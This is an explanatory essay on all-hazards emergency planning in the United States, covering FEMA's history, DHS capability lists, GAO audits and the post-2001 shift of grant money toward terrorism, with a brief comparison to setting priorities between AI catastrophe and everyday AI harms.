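# All-Hazards Approaches in Emergency Management and Health Security, and What They Suggest for Putting AI Catastrophe and Everyday AI Harms on One Agenda

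## What an all-hazards approach is, and how one threat can crowd out others

An all-hazards approach prepares for many kinds of emergency through shared plans, organisations and capabilities, with additions for particular hazards. A county that works this way writes a single plan for warning, evacuating and housing people, and adds whatever else a flood, earthquake or chemical spill requires. US emergency management has followed the approach since the 1990s. Governments took a related step in public health when they widened the International Health Regulations, the treaty on the cross-border spread of disease, beyond a short list of named infections.

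An all-hazards approach is attractive mostly because it saves money, since the same radios, shelters and trained staff can serve in very different emergencies. But when one agency handles several threats from a single budget, spending more time and money on one leaves less for the others.

### From civil defence to FEMA

The American version grew out of preparation for war. In 1950 Congress passed the Civil Defense Act, which centralised programmes to protect the population against nuclear attack. For decades, federal involvement in natural disasters was "mostly ad hoc and too little, too late", according to a history the Hoover Institution published after Hurricane Katrina.

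Lucie (2019), in *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War*, recounts how state governors and emergency managers, whose priorities differed from Washington's, tried from the 1950s onwards to redirect civil defence money towards floods and storms. More and more of it went to "dual use" equipment and training, which a government buys for one hazard but can also use for another. In 1980 Congress passed a compromise that let states spend federal civil defence funds on natural and technological disasters. FEMA's *Introduction to Emergency Management* (1990), a course manual for local officials, lists three conditions: the spending had to be consistent with preparedness for attack, contribute to it and not detract from it.

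Disaster programmes had meanwhile multiplied, as each major hurricane and earthquake between 1964 and 1972 produced new legislation. By the late 1970s, the many agencies involved sometimes worked against one another. President Jimmy Carter responded to complaints from the states by combining more than 100 programmes into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979. He hoped that a central agency would allow "more rational decisions on the relative costs and benefits" of different ways of dealing with disasters. But to avoid a fight with Congress, he transferred staff, political appointees and procedures unchanged. One participant, quoted in the Hoover Institution history, compared this to baking a cake with the flour still in its sack and the eggs still in their carton.

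FEMA's programmes stayed separate for more than a decade. According to Lucie, nearly half the agency still worked on civil defence and other military-related tasks in the early 1990s, and almost a third of its 2,746 full-time employees held classified positions. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew left 160,000 people homeless in south Florida. FEMA owned modern satellite phones, but its national security division controlled them, and the hurricane team bought walkie-talkies from Radio Shack when communications were down. The agency had coped adequately with routine disasters, which exceed local resources but which the system can handle with outside help, but Andrew was a catastrophe, meaning that it overwhelmed the response system itself.

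Congress told FEMA to improve or face abolition. James Lee Witt, who had run the emergency office in Arkansas, became FEMA's director under President Clinton. In 1993 he reorganised the agency around the slogan "all hazards, all phases". He gave priority to programmes that could serve in a range of disasters, reasoning that nobody could know which hazard would dominate in a given year. He closed the national security division and reassigned more than 100 defence and security staff. That summer, FEMA sent communications vehicles once reserved for national security to the Midwest floods. The agency's reputation recovered quickly.

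Not everyone accepted the slogan. A longtime FEMA employee quoted in a Hoover Institution piece said Witt "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others". Lucie is harsher. He says that the all-hazards mission had become a synonym for natural disasters, and that two years after the reorganisation FEMA devoted 4.5 positions to its duty of preparing national resources for a security emergency. Lucie is arguing for a revival of civil defence, and a steep cut was easy to defend in 1993 because the Soviet Union had just collapsed. Still, the episode shows that an agency can adopt the all-hazards name and concentrate on one family of hazards in the same reorganisation.

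### Planning by function

FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996) bases all-hazards planning on one observation: "While the causes of emergencies vary greatly, the potential effects of emergencies do not." Earthquakes, floods and hurricanes all force people from their homes, so a jurisdiction can plan once for sheltering and feeding them, then adjust the plan for how quickly each hazard strikes, how long it lasts and how wide an area it affects.

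The resulting plan has layers. A basic plan sets out legal authority, the overall organisation and who is responsible for what. Functional annexes each cover one broad task, such as warning, evacuation or shelter. Hazard-specific appendices are attached to the annexes they modify. For instance, an earthquake appendix to the shelter annex might require engineers to inspect school gymnasiums before anyone sleeps in them, while a hurricane appendix might specify how long before landfall to open them. At the lowest level, each crew follows checklists and standard procedures.

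FEMA gave three reasons for planning by function instead of writing a separate plan for each hazard: planners avoid duplicating work, the generic functions also apply in emergencies no one anticipated, and the appendices let a jurisdiction put more effort into its greatest risks. Because of the appendices, planning by function never required treating all hazards as equally important.

Emergency managers divide their work into four phases, which the FEMA guide defines. Mitigation means lasting measures that reduce exposure to a hazard, its probability or the loss it could cause. Examples include zoning, building codes, buying and clearing houses on a flood plain, and fastening water heaters to walls. Preparedness deals with the remaining danger through staff, equipment, plans, training and exercises. Response starts when the emergency does and includes warning, evacuation, rescue and medical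 care. Recovery restores power and water first, then homes and businesses, preferably rebuilding them so that the next flood does less damage. Because recovery can include mitigation in this way, FEMA's 1990 course taught the phases as a cycle.

Prevention differs somewhat from the other stages of emergency management because it usually means stopping a deliberate attack before it happens, which is work for police and intelligence services. Hurricanes and other natural hazards can't be stopped this way. The Tuscaloosa County EMA, a county emergency office in Alabama, describes prevention as a fifth stage that drew notice after the bombings of 1993 and 1995 and the attacks of September 2001. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) lists it as one of five "mission areas", alongside protection, mitigation, response and recovery.

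The case for planning around common effects is strongest for response, since a shelter can house people whatever forced them from their homes. Prevention targets causes, and much of mitigation targets the particular way a hazard does damage. A levee, for example, doesn't protect against a bomb. So even an agency with an excellent shared response plan must choose between hazards when it spends on the other phases.

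### Three claims under one name

People who defend or attack "all-hazards" often mean different things by it. The term can mean that plans for different hazards should share functions, that budgets should be pooled so money can move between hazards, or that one body should hold the mandate for all of them. A government can accept any of these claims and reject the rest.

The case for shared functions is that different hazards have similar effects. Agencies don't have to merge to share functions, since ten agencies can use the same evacuation plan. The case for pooled budgets is that no one knows which hazard will come next, and money that the law reserves for oil spills goes unused in a year of hurricanes. Carter made the case for a single mandate, arguing that someone has to be in a position to compare hazards and act on the comparison.

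US emergency management has sometimes been only partly integrated across hazards. Under the 1980 rule on dual use, states shared staff and equipment for different hazards, but Congress kept the civil defence budget tied to preparing for attack. FEMA had the opposite arrangement in 1992, when it was a single agency with a single mandate but its hurricane team could not use the satellite phones.

The risk of crowding out differs among the three claims. Shared functions take nothing away from any hazard. Pooled budgets can let money for one threat be diverted to another, though reserving resources for a single threat has drawbacks too, as the walkie-talkies of 1992 showed. A single mandate seems to both help and hurt. It creates an official who can weigh hazards against each other, but it also lets that official's view of the threat, or the president's, determine how all of them are handled.

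This ambiguity also appears in presidential policy. *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, an executive order President Trump issued in March 2025, directed officials to review national preparedness policies to "move away from an all-hazards approach". It called for a shift from an all-hazards to a "risk-informed" approach for critical infrastructure, and ordered a National Risk Register to quantify risks and inform federal budget priorities. Contrasting all-hazards with risk-informed planning makes sense if "all-hazards" means equal attention to every hazard, but it makes little sense given the 1996 planning doctrine, which already called for jurisdictions to put extra effort into their greatest risks.

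### Shares, dollars and harm

A threat can lose ground on a shared agenda in several ways, which people tend to confuse when they argue about budgets. Dilution happens when a threat loses attention or money because its agenda now covers many other threats. For example, a flood office that takes on ten new duties may neglect floods without favouring anything else. Capture happens when one threat takes most of the attention or money on an agenda that nominally covers many. Displacement happens when one threat receives less because another receives more.

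Invented figures for an agency with two responsibilities, floods and terrorist attacks, show how far apart these can lie.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, case A | Year 2, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | $80m | $90m | $60m |
| Attacks | $20m | $210m | $240m |
| Total | $100m | $300m | $300m |
| Floods' share | 80% | 30% | 20% |

Attacks dominate the agenda in both versions of the second year. In case A, the share for floods falls from 80 to 30 per cent, but the flood programme has $10 million more than before, so the smaller share is not a cut. In case B, the flood programme loses $20 million. That loss is displacement only if the growth in spending on attacks caused it, and legislators might have been planning to trim flood works anyway. The real figures after 2001 look more like case B. According to the History News Network's *Desert, Storm*, federal anti-terrorism grants grew more than thirteenfold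 by August 2004, while FEMA's main grants to states and localities shrank by a third.

None of this shows that money was misallocated, meaning that moving some of it between threats would reduce expected harm. A threat that receives 70 per cent of a budget may be getting far too much, or it may warrant 90 per cent. To find out, an analyst has to estimate how much harm the next dollar spent on each threat would avoid. For a programme against a rare event, a rough estimate is the yearly probability of the event, times the loss it would cause, times the fraction of that loss the programme would prevent, divided by the programme's yearly cost.

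Suppose an attack would cost $50 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. A programme that costs $10 million a year and would cut the loss by 2 per cent avoids $10 million of expected harm annually, or one dollar for each dollar spent. For floods and storms, the Illinois Times reported in 2004 that FEMA estimated mitigation saved roughly $2 in recovery costs per dollar. On those figures, the agency should move money from attacks to floods. If the yearly chance of the attack were 4 per cent, the same programme would avoid $4 of harm per dollar, and the agency should move money from floods to attacks.

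Hardly anyone can tell a 1 per cent risk from a 4 per cent risk when the event has happened once or never. Attacks lack the long damage records that floods have, so a comparison of the two depends on the probability of an attack, the number with the weakest evidence. The flood figure counts recovery costs but leaves out lives, and the average return on past projects may be a poor guide to the return on the next one, because sensible officials do the best projects first. A radio network paid for from the terrorism budget may also save people in a flood, in which case the accounts overstate how much funding flood protection has lost.

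Anyone who claims that resources are misallocated therefore needs at least a rough estimate of harm avoided. Many people who complain that a hazard is neglected cite only its share of the budget. They may be right, but the budget share alone is not enough to show it.

The same care applies to artificial intelligence. In the best-known American case, terrorism, a rare and dreaded threat, gained priority after 2001 over common ones such as floods and storms. People who worry about AI catastrophe, meaning harm from AI on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, mostly expect the opposite. They fear that if governments put it on one agenda with everyday AI harms such as fraud, discrimination, deepfakes, unsafe chatbots and job loss, the harms that already have victims will take up the attention and money. FEMA's shift in 1993 from preparing for nuclear war to preparing for storms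 seems closer to what they fear, though the nuclear threat had just receded, while they believe the AI threat is growing. If shared agendas generally favour the most dreaded threat, AI catastrophe would gain from being grouped with everyday harms, and victims of fraud would have more reason to object. If shared agendas favour whatever struck last, priorities will depend largely on which kind of AI harm strikes first.

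## How much preparation for one hazard serves another

If nearly all preparation for one hazard also served the others, it would hardly matter which one Congress intended its funding to address.

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) after the attacks of September 2001, and the department absorbed FEMA. DHS later listed what the country's emergency services should be able to do. In 2005, government auditors estimated the overlap in preparation for different hazards by checking how much of that list applied only to terrorism.

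### From 15 scenarios to 36 capabilities

In December 2003 President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write a national preparedness goal for all hazards. The department used a method called capabilities-based planning, in which planners work out what responders would have to do across a wide range of emergencies, rather than trying to predict the next one. They then build those abilities as far as the money allows. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced each step of the process in *Homeland Security* (2005).

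Planners began with 15 scenarios from the president's Homeland Security Council. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea, 2005) lists the damage that planners projected for each. A nuclear device in a large city would force at least 450,000 people to leave. The pandemic would kill 87,000 people and put 300,000 in hospital. Terrorists spraying a blister agent over a football stadium would kill 150 people but send 70,000 to hospital.

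The Council left out emergencies that it thought responders already handled well, and those that would need only some of the capabilities required by another scenario. That removed industrial accidents and floods, the most frequent natural disaster in the United States. DHS officials told GAO that they had considered consequences but not probabilities, because the probability of an attack was so uncertain. Setting probabilities aside is reasonable when deciding what belongs on the list, since even an unlikely scenario can reveal an overlooked task, but it doesn't help in deciding how much of each thing to buy.

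DHS then listed the tasks each scenario would require. After merging duplicates, it had a Universal Task List of more than 1,600 tasks. With state and local officials, it picked out about 300 of them as critical, mostly ones that would save lives, prevent serious injuries or limit major damage to property. For the pandemic, these included coordinating medical services, immunising people and managing public information.

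The last step was to group the critical tasks into 36 target capabilities, each with a target result. For "mass prophylaxis" (giving preventive drugs or vaccines to a whole population), the target was to reach everyone affected in time to prevent deaths. DHS did not expect any town to have all 36 capabilities itself, and a town could also meet the standard by arranging to borrow from its neighbours or the federal government.

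The number has since changed. Security Today's *DHS Announces National Preparedness Guidelines* (2007) gives 37 capabilities for the final guidelines, and a later GAO report gives 32.

### What the auditors counted

GAO read DHS's definitions of 36 capabilities to see whether each applied only to terrorism. Thirty also applied to natural or accidental disasters, and DHS officials agreed with the classification.

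| Type of capability | Number | Also serve natural or accidental disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and communications | 2 | 2 |
| Prevention | 5 | 0 |
| Protection | 5 | 4 |
| Response | 21 | 21 |
| Recovery | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 30 |

DHS reserved only one protection capability for terrorism, guarding critical infrastructure, and even that included much ordinary mitigation. Shatterproof glass, for instance, protects people in a storm as well as in a bombing. DHS itself had estimated from the 15 scenarios that about 80 per cent of the necessary tasks would come up whichever scenario occurred.

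Much of the preparation for one hazard serves another because, as FEMA's 1996 guide observed, different emergencies have similar effects. One expert told GAO that the response at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 combined five familiar tasks: handling a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure and a crime scene, and controlling crowds. Different hazards can also bring worried but unharmed people to hospitals. After the World Trade Center attack, about 15 uninjured people came in out of worry for every person who sought treatment for smoke inhalation. A public health official expected healthy people to do the same during an outbreak of SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003.

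The auditors also interviewed 69 emergency departments and state officials in ten states. Of the 54 departments that answered a question about response, 37 said that responding to terrorism was very similar to responding to other emergencies, or more similar than different. For recovery, 31 of 51 said the same. But for prevention, 29 of 52 said that terrorism was very different, or more different than similar. GAO chose the departments for variety, not at random, so the results cannot be generalised to others. The answers are also impressions, and most of the respondents can't have handled a chemical or biological attack. Twelve departments named radiological and biological attacks among the events they were least prepared for.

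### What a count of capabilities leaves out

Thirty of the 36 capabilities, or 83 per cent, are shared, but the proportion of preparedness money that helps against every hazard could be very different. The count gives each capability equal weight, however much it costs and however much harm it prevents, so managing volunteers counts as much as treating a sudden surge of patients. If the 30 shared capabilities cost $1 million each and the other six cost $20 million each, the shared ones would account for only a fifth of the spending.

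The categories are also loose, since "all-hazards" here meant only that a capability had some use outside terrorism. Mass prophylaxis and quarantine are both among the 30, though neither does much for people trapped by an earthquake. Bomb disposal counts because police bomb squads also deal with ordinary criminals. DHS had combined the response to weapons of mass destruction with the response to chemical spills, which, as GAO notes, made it an all-hazards capability by definition. If DHS had listed the two separately, the count might have been 30 out of 37.

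Definitions affected the result for prevention too. DHS defined prevention as deterring, detecting and stopping terrorists, so every prevention capability had to be specific to terrorism. Safety inspections prevent chemical accidents and vaccines prevent epidemics, but neither fits the definition. Still, checking valves for corrosion is unlikely to uncover a bomb plot, so the broad finding that prevention is specific to each hazard would probably hold under a broader definition.

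DHS's 80 per cent figure has the same weakness, because it is a share of tasks, not of dollars or lives. No better measure existed, and GAO found that without basic standards for comparing responders' performance, it was difficult to tell what the grants had achieved. Because the scenarios didn't account for probability, it was also unclear how DHS would decide which gaps to fill first.

Most of the DHS grant money that responders received was for terrorism, but state and local officials told GAO that they had found other uses for most of what they bought with it. They liked dual use partly because crews stay good at using equipment they work with every day, while equipment for rare attacks ends up "rotting on the shelf". On this view, a fire department that uses its chemical protection suits at tanker spills is better prepared for a nerve agent than one that keeps them in storage.

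But a capability can be useful against many hazards and still get little funding. In *2024 National Preparedness Report*, a blog post on FEMA's annual review, Riecker points to mass care, which includes sheltering and feeding people after almost any kind of disaster. FEMA had called it a high priority the year before, yet it remained among the capabilities with the lowest investment and the lowest achievement.

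### A test in Israeli hospitals

Few studies have directly tested whether a place that prepares well for one hazard is also ready for others. Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, studied 24 general hospitals in Israel, where national policy already required hospitals to prepare for different emergencies in similar ways. Inspectors scored each hospital's preparedness for mass casualties, toxic chemicals, and biological outbreaks or attacks, using 490 items such as whether the emergency department had at least 15 protective masks available. Of these items, 239 applied to all three kinds of event and the rest to only one.

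Hospitals that did well on one kind of emergency tended to do well on the others. The rank correlations ran from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the hospitals come in exactly the same order. Squaring those figures shows that a hospital's rank on one emergency accounts for 21 to 30 per cent of the variation in its rank on another, which is a real overlap but well below 80 per cent.

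Training carried over better than equipment. Hospitals with good drills for one emergency had better overall scores for each of the other two, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.57. For equipment, only one of the six comparisons across emergencies was statistically significant. With 24 hospitals, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but the pattern makes sense. Staff who know how to take orders, sort patients and call for help can do so in a new emergency, as Nigeria's polio workers did when Ebola arrived, while equipment such as a decontamination shower is less adaptable.

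These results don't show that drilling for one emergency improves readiness for another. Adini and colleagues say that strong leadership could produce good scores on everything. If the 239 common items count towards all three scores, as they seem to, part of the correlation also comes from this overlap. So the recommendation that policymakers discourage separate plans for each kind of emergency goes further than the data support. Two US health officials, Marcozzi and Lurie, welcomed the study in their 2012 commentary *Measuring healthcare preparedness*, but called the evidence for much of health preparedness "scant". They thought it hard to link plans and procedures to the outcome that matters, which is fewer deaths and injuries. The Israeli scores come from inspections, not emergencies, so they don't show that link either.

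### When a disaster becomes a catastrophe

Even capacity that works for every type of hazard may not work for every size of event. E. L. Quarantelli, founding director of the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, argued for decades that catastrophes differ in kind from disasters, much as disasters differ from everyday emergencies. In *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (2000), he held that the distinction should change how people plan. He returned to the distinction after Hurricane Katrina in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council.

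A disaster leaves most of the community intact. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985 destroyed less than 2 per cent of the city's housing, and people who lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives. In a catastrophe such as Hurricane Hugo, which destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 per cent of the homes on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, hardly anyone had a relative nearby with a usable spare room. A catastrophe also hits the responders. Hurricane Andrew wrecked police stations, fire stations and medical centres in south Florida, and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed practically all the medical staff in some Indonesian towns. Nearby communities can't help because they need help themselves.

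This is a problem for the DHS plan, which let towns count borrowed capacity as their own. Ten towns can each rely on the same neighbour's rescue team as long as only one needs it at a time. A catastrophe also reduces supply while increasing demand. For example, a county with 5,000 shelter beds can house everyone if a storm displaces 4,000 people. If a much larger storm displaces 50,000 people and destroys half the beds, the remaining 2,500 are enough for 5 per cent of them.

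Quarantelli also doubted the incident command system, a standard chain of command for emergency response that began with California wildfires. He called it "a dubious arrangement even for disasters" and thought it even less suitable for catastrophes, where households, hotels and hospitals have to make their own decisions and nobody can control them from the centre. DHS had told states to adopt the system, however, and 12 officials told GAO that they had long used it for all sorts of emergencies. These officials evidently found it useful, but most of their experience would have come from smaller events, so the disagreement may be partly about scale.

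He thought that preparation for disasters is still of some use in a catastrophe. In the SSRC essay he says that people seldom panic in either, that neighbours help one another, and that plans work best when they ask people to do things close to their normal routine. The big differences are in organisations, which in a catastrophe are slower to assess the situation, pass on worse information and find it harder to coordinate.

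Terrorism is harder to classify. Quarantelli noted that officials often thought of a biological or nuclear attack as a possible catastrophe, but he did not settle how to classify attacks. Most bombings are closer to the disasters that emergency services are used to. The evidence for shared capacity is therefore strongest for smaller attacks, while much of the official fear after 2001 was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

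### When a general dollar beats a specific one

The choice between shared and specific preparation comes down to a fairly simple rule. Let v₁ be the value of one more dollar of effective preparation for hazard 1, measured in harm avoided, and v₂ and v₃ the same for hazards 2 and 3. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the share of general capacity that would be usable against each. A dollar of general capacity is then worth

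s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃

and a planner should prefer it to a dollar spent only on hazard k when this sum is greater than v_k. The shares can add up to more than 1, because the same radio may help in a flood this year and a bombing next year. That stops being true if the hazards strike together and need the radio at the same time.

Suppose v is 5 for the first hazard, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. The two cases below differ only in how effective general capacity is against the first hazard.

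| Hazard | Value of a specific dollar | Usable share, case A | Worth, case A | Usable share, case B | Worth, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Third | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| General dollar | | | 3.9 | | 5.4 |

In case A, a dollar of general spending is worth 3.9 and a dollar of specific spending on the first hazard is worth 5, so specific spending is better. In case B, the general dollar is worth 5.4, which makes general spending better. The two are equal when the first share is 0.52. The first hazard need not be terrorism. In a town that floods every spring, it could well be flooding, and the specific spending could be on a levee.

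Because returns diminish, planners have to reapply the rule as they spend, and they will often end up with a mixture of general and hazard-specific capacity. If they have already spent on each hazard separately until an extra dollar is worth the same everywhere, the rule simplifies to buying general capacity if the shares add up to more than 1.

Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009) reach a matching result from the cost side in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*. In their model, a defender can protect against a natural disaster, terrorism or both at once, and stops buying joint protection when it costs more than the two separate kinds together. If a unit of flood protection costs $3 and a unit of attack protection costs $2, a joint unit is worth buying at $4 but not at $6, because the two cost $5 separately.

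Terrorism complicates the rule because terrorists respond to defences. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, a game-theory paper, finds that more spending on defence can lead an attacker to try harder or to try less, so v for terrorism isn't a fixed number. Attackers can also switch targets. Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier, in *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, assume that an attacker picks the target with the highest expected damage. Suppose two undefended buildings are worth 100 and 90. If guards halve the chance of a successful attack on the first, the attacker moves to the second, and the expected loss falls only from 100 to 90. Border security that halves the chance for both buildings would cut it to 50. This favours broad protection over guarding single targets, but only within terrorism, since border security doesn't protect against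 floods.

The shares are the hardest numbers to find. Neither GAO nor Adini and colleagues measured them, and DHS's 80 per cent can't be used as a share of 0.8, because the remaining fifth of the tasks may decide whether people live. In a chemical attack, ambulances and radios are of limited use if nobody can identify the agent. The share for a given hazard also falls as the event gets bigger, for the reasons Quarantelli gave. General capacity could be close to case B for a truck bomb and below case A for a nuclear bomb.

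Uncertainty about which threat is serious is a weaker argument for general spending than it looks, though people often make it. Suppose v for the first hazard is equally likely to be 9 or 1. In case B, a general dollar is worth 1.2 less than a specific one if the threat turns out to be serious and 2 more if it doesn't. In case A, it is worth 3.9 less or 1.7 more. The average value of a specific dollar is still 5, so on average neither comparison changes. Hazards that nobody has thought of are a better argument, because no one can buy specific protection against them and general capacity may still help. In case A, they would have to add 1.1 to the value of a general dollar to change the answer.

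## How terrorism came to lead US emergency preparedness, 2001 to 2005

The United States officially kept an all-hazards approach throughout the four years after the attacks of September 2001. President Bush ordered this approach in two directives in 2003, and GAO found that the main national plans DHS drew up in response all followed it. But by fiscal 2005, almost three-quarters of DHS grant money for first responders (the fire, police, medical and other crews who reach an emergency first) went to programmes aimed explicitly at terrorism. Spending could differ from the plans because Congress set the budgets while DHS wrote the plans, and most of the money was provided before the plans were written.

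### Before the attacks

Natural hazards had lost some priority before September 2001. Project Impact, which GAO lists among FEMA's mitigation programmes, helped communities reduce disaster damage in advance. The Bush administration proposed ending it in its first budget, early in 2001, and the programme closed. Counterterrorism spending after the attacks can't have prompted that decision, though it may have made the programme harder to revive. The loss of one programme is weak evidence of how total spending on mitigation changed.

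In 1998 the Justice Department had set up the Office for Domestic Preparedness to help state and local responders get specialised training and equipment for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. FEMA's all-hazards planning also covered terrorism, but after the September 11 attacks Congress could also send money through an office devoted solely to it. The office's grant awards rose sevenfold in one year, from $436 million in fiscal 2002 to about $3.1 billion in fiscal 2003, according to figures GAO gave Congress in April 2005. Awards were $3.3 billion in 2005, but that total included programmes the office had taken over from other agencies.

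### FEMA loses its preparedness grants

DHS opened in March 2003 and absorbed both FEMA and the Office for Domestic Preparedness, but placed them in separate directorates. FEMA joined Emergency Preparedness and Response, while the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which focused on terrorism, went to Border and Transportation Security.

State and local officials complained that homeland security grants were fragmented. In January 2004 Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, told Congress that he would create a "one-stop shop" by merging the Office for Domestic Preparedness with a small office for relations with states and localities. The merged office reported directly to him. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2005 Appropriations for First Responder Preparedness* (2006) lists the programmes that left FEMA. The Office for Domestic Preparedness took over FEMA's firefighter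 grants and its Citizen Corps volunteer programme in fiscal 2004. In March 2004 Ridge moved the Emergency Management Performance Grants, which help states and localities prepare for all hazards, out of FEMA. DHS also told the merged office, not FEMA, to write the national preparedness goal.

Ridge's change addressed a real complaint by letting states apply for several grants at once. But it put the programmes that served all hazards in an office whose core had only ever worked on terrorism. It also separated preparation from response, because FEMA would still help run the response to a hurricane but no longer managed the main grants that helped states plan for one.

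DHS now had a single mandate for all hazards, and its Secretary could compare them, much as Carter had wanted, but it had no pooled budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fiscal Year 2005 Homeland Security Grant Program*, the six grants in the consolidated programme kept "their separate identities and funding allocations". Congress had created separate grants and put most of the money into those for terrorism, so terrorism did not compete with other hazards for shared funds.

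### Two presidential directives

In February 2003, Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 (HSPD-5), which GAO reprints in full. Bush called for "a single, comprehensive approach" to terrorist attacks, major disasters and other emergencies, and put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of federal coordination. The government had treated "crisis management" (the police and intelligence work of stopping or solving an attack) separately from "consequence management" (rescue and relief), and the directive joined the two. The Attorney General kept the lead in criminal investigations.

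DHS responded with a National Response Plan and a standard system for commanding any response, based partly on the incident command system that Quarantelli doubted. From fiscal 2005, federal agencies had to require recipients of their preparedness grants to adopt the standard system. States therefore had to accept an all-hazards way of working to receive money that was mostly for terrorism preparedness.

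The second directive, HSPD-8, followed in December 2003 and dealt with preparedness. It ordered a national all-hazards preparedness goal, which led to the 15 scenarios and 36 capabilities. Bush asked for targets that would "appropriately balance" the threat and magnitude of different emergencies against the resources needed to deal with them. GAO summarises the directive as requiring an all-hazards approach with "special emphasis" on terrorism. The text supports that summary, since it singles out terrorism with "especially" or "particularly" five times and does not name any natural hazard. For example, grants were to build capacity for "major events, especially terrorism", and states' strategies were to address areas at higher risk, "especially to terrorism".

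The emphasis on terrorism had a reasonable defence, but that defence better supports favouring large events over small ones than favouring terrorism over hurricanes. HSPD-8 said that federal aid was not mainly for "normal local first responder operations". Towns already pay for fire engines and flood rescue because they use them, but few would buy nerve agent detectors on their own. If federal money is meant to fill gaps that local taxpayers leave, a disproportionate share should go to rare threats. A hurricane that overwhelms a state is also beyond normal local operations, so the same reasoning applies to it.

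Funding had already shifted toward terrorism when President Bush signed HSPD-8 in December 2003. In fiscal 2003, which ended that September, Congress gave terrorism programmes $2.5 billion and all-hazards programmes $918 million. The main state grant was based on the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 11 attacks. HSPD-8 then made the priority on terrorism part of national planning.

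### Scenarios, grant conditions and training

Twelve of the 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism. Four were chemical attacks and four were biological attacks, so each type outnumbered the natural disasters. DHS officials told GAO that they worried less about planning for natural disasters because they had long experience with them, actuarial data and known seasonal patterns.

The scenarios could also affect budgets. Bea expected the new system's documents to guide federal funding decisions and shape how officials set priorities. Some state and local officials and outside experts told GAO that the scenarios did not seem to reflect a risk assessment, and questioned how plausible they were and why so many involved terrorism. DHS answered that it had never meant the scenarios as predictions or rankings.

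The bias towards terrorism weakened in the later stages of planning, so DHS's plans neglected natural disasters less than the scenarios alone suggest. Most of the 36 capabilities derived from the scenarios also applied to natural or accidental disasters. GAO judged that six of the seven national priorities DHS named in April 2005 were generally applicable to all hazards. The exception was detecting and responding to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

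Grant conditions had a more direct effect. Congress required states and cities to use the three largest programmes against terrorism:

- State Homeland Security Grants paid for preparing for and responding to terrorist attacks.
- The Urban Area Security Initiative did the same in large cities at high risk, with a focus on weapons of mass destruction.
- Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention grants helped police to stop attacks.

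DHS officials said that most of their assistance had to be linked to terrorism-related tasks. They had not designed their list of approved equipment for other emergencies, but considered dual use "reasonable, acceptable, and expected". They said the rules had allowed it even before DHS began to promote it in fiscal 2005, and that states were responsible for asking if they were unsure. State and local officials evidently found the rules stricter than that, since 37 of the 69 departments GAO interviewed wanted more flexibility from DHS or their state to prepare for more likely events.

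The terrorism grants also came on easier terms, because states did not have to match them. The Congressional Research Service notes that Emergency Management Performance Grants, the all-hazards grants, were the only part of the consolidated programme that required states to match the federal money. To receive $1 million from these grants, a state had to contribute $1 million of its own, in cash or in kind.

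The rules also barred states from using the consolidated grants to hire staff, which many state and local officials considered critical. Ridge told a Senate committee that paying the salaries of state and local employees was not a federal role. Equipment made up 78 per cent of planned spending under the state grants and 74 per cent under the urban ones in fiscal 2004, according to GAO. Planning came next, at about 10 per cent. In the Israeli hospitals, equipment seemed to carry over between hazards less well than training did. If that is true more generally, the grants favoured the preparation less likely to help with other hazards.

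Responders saw the same emphasis on terrorism in training and exercises. Of the 39 departments that answered GAO's question, 31 disagreed that DHS's training programmes, exercises and grants focused on all hazards. Officials from four departments said that DHS demanded too much emphasis on terrorism in requests for equipment and training. The sample was not random, and 30 departments did not answer this question, but the budget figures support the responders' view of the grants.

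### What happened to the money

GAO compared appropriations for first responder programmes focused on terrorism with those for programmes covering all hazards. The table adds the all-hazards share of each year's total.

| Fiscal year | Terrorism programmes | All-hazards programmes | All-hazards share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $130m | $103m | 44% |
| 2003 | $2,500m | $918m | 27% |
| 2004 | $2,925m | $1,000m | 25% |
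| 2005 | $2,385m | $960m | 29% |
| 2006 (proposed) | $2,640m | $720m | 21% |

In fiscal 2002, each group received between $400 million and $540 million.

Funding for all-hazards programmes rose about ninefold between 2001 and 2005, while funding for terrorism programmes rose about eighteenfold. All-hazards funding grew until 2004, then fell by $40 million, or 4 per cent, in 2005. Terrorism funding fell by $540 million, or 18 per cent, that year, so the all-hazards share rose slightly.

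The History News Network's figures show FEMA's main grants to states and localities shrinking, but they need not conflict with GAO's, because the two counts cover different programmes. Of the $960 million for all hazards in 2005, $715 million went to fire departments, mostly for protection against fire and related hazards. Another $180 million went to Emergency Management Performance Grants, the same amount as in 2004, and $65 million went to smaller programmes. Because fire departments received most of the total, a cut in money for planning evacuations or shelters could go unnoticed. GAO's series also leaves out mitigation programmes such as Project Impact.

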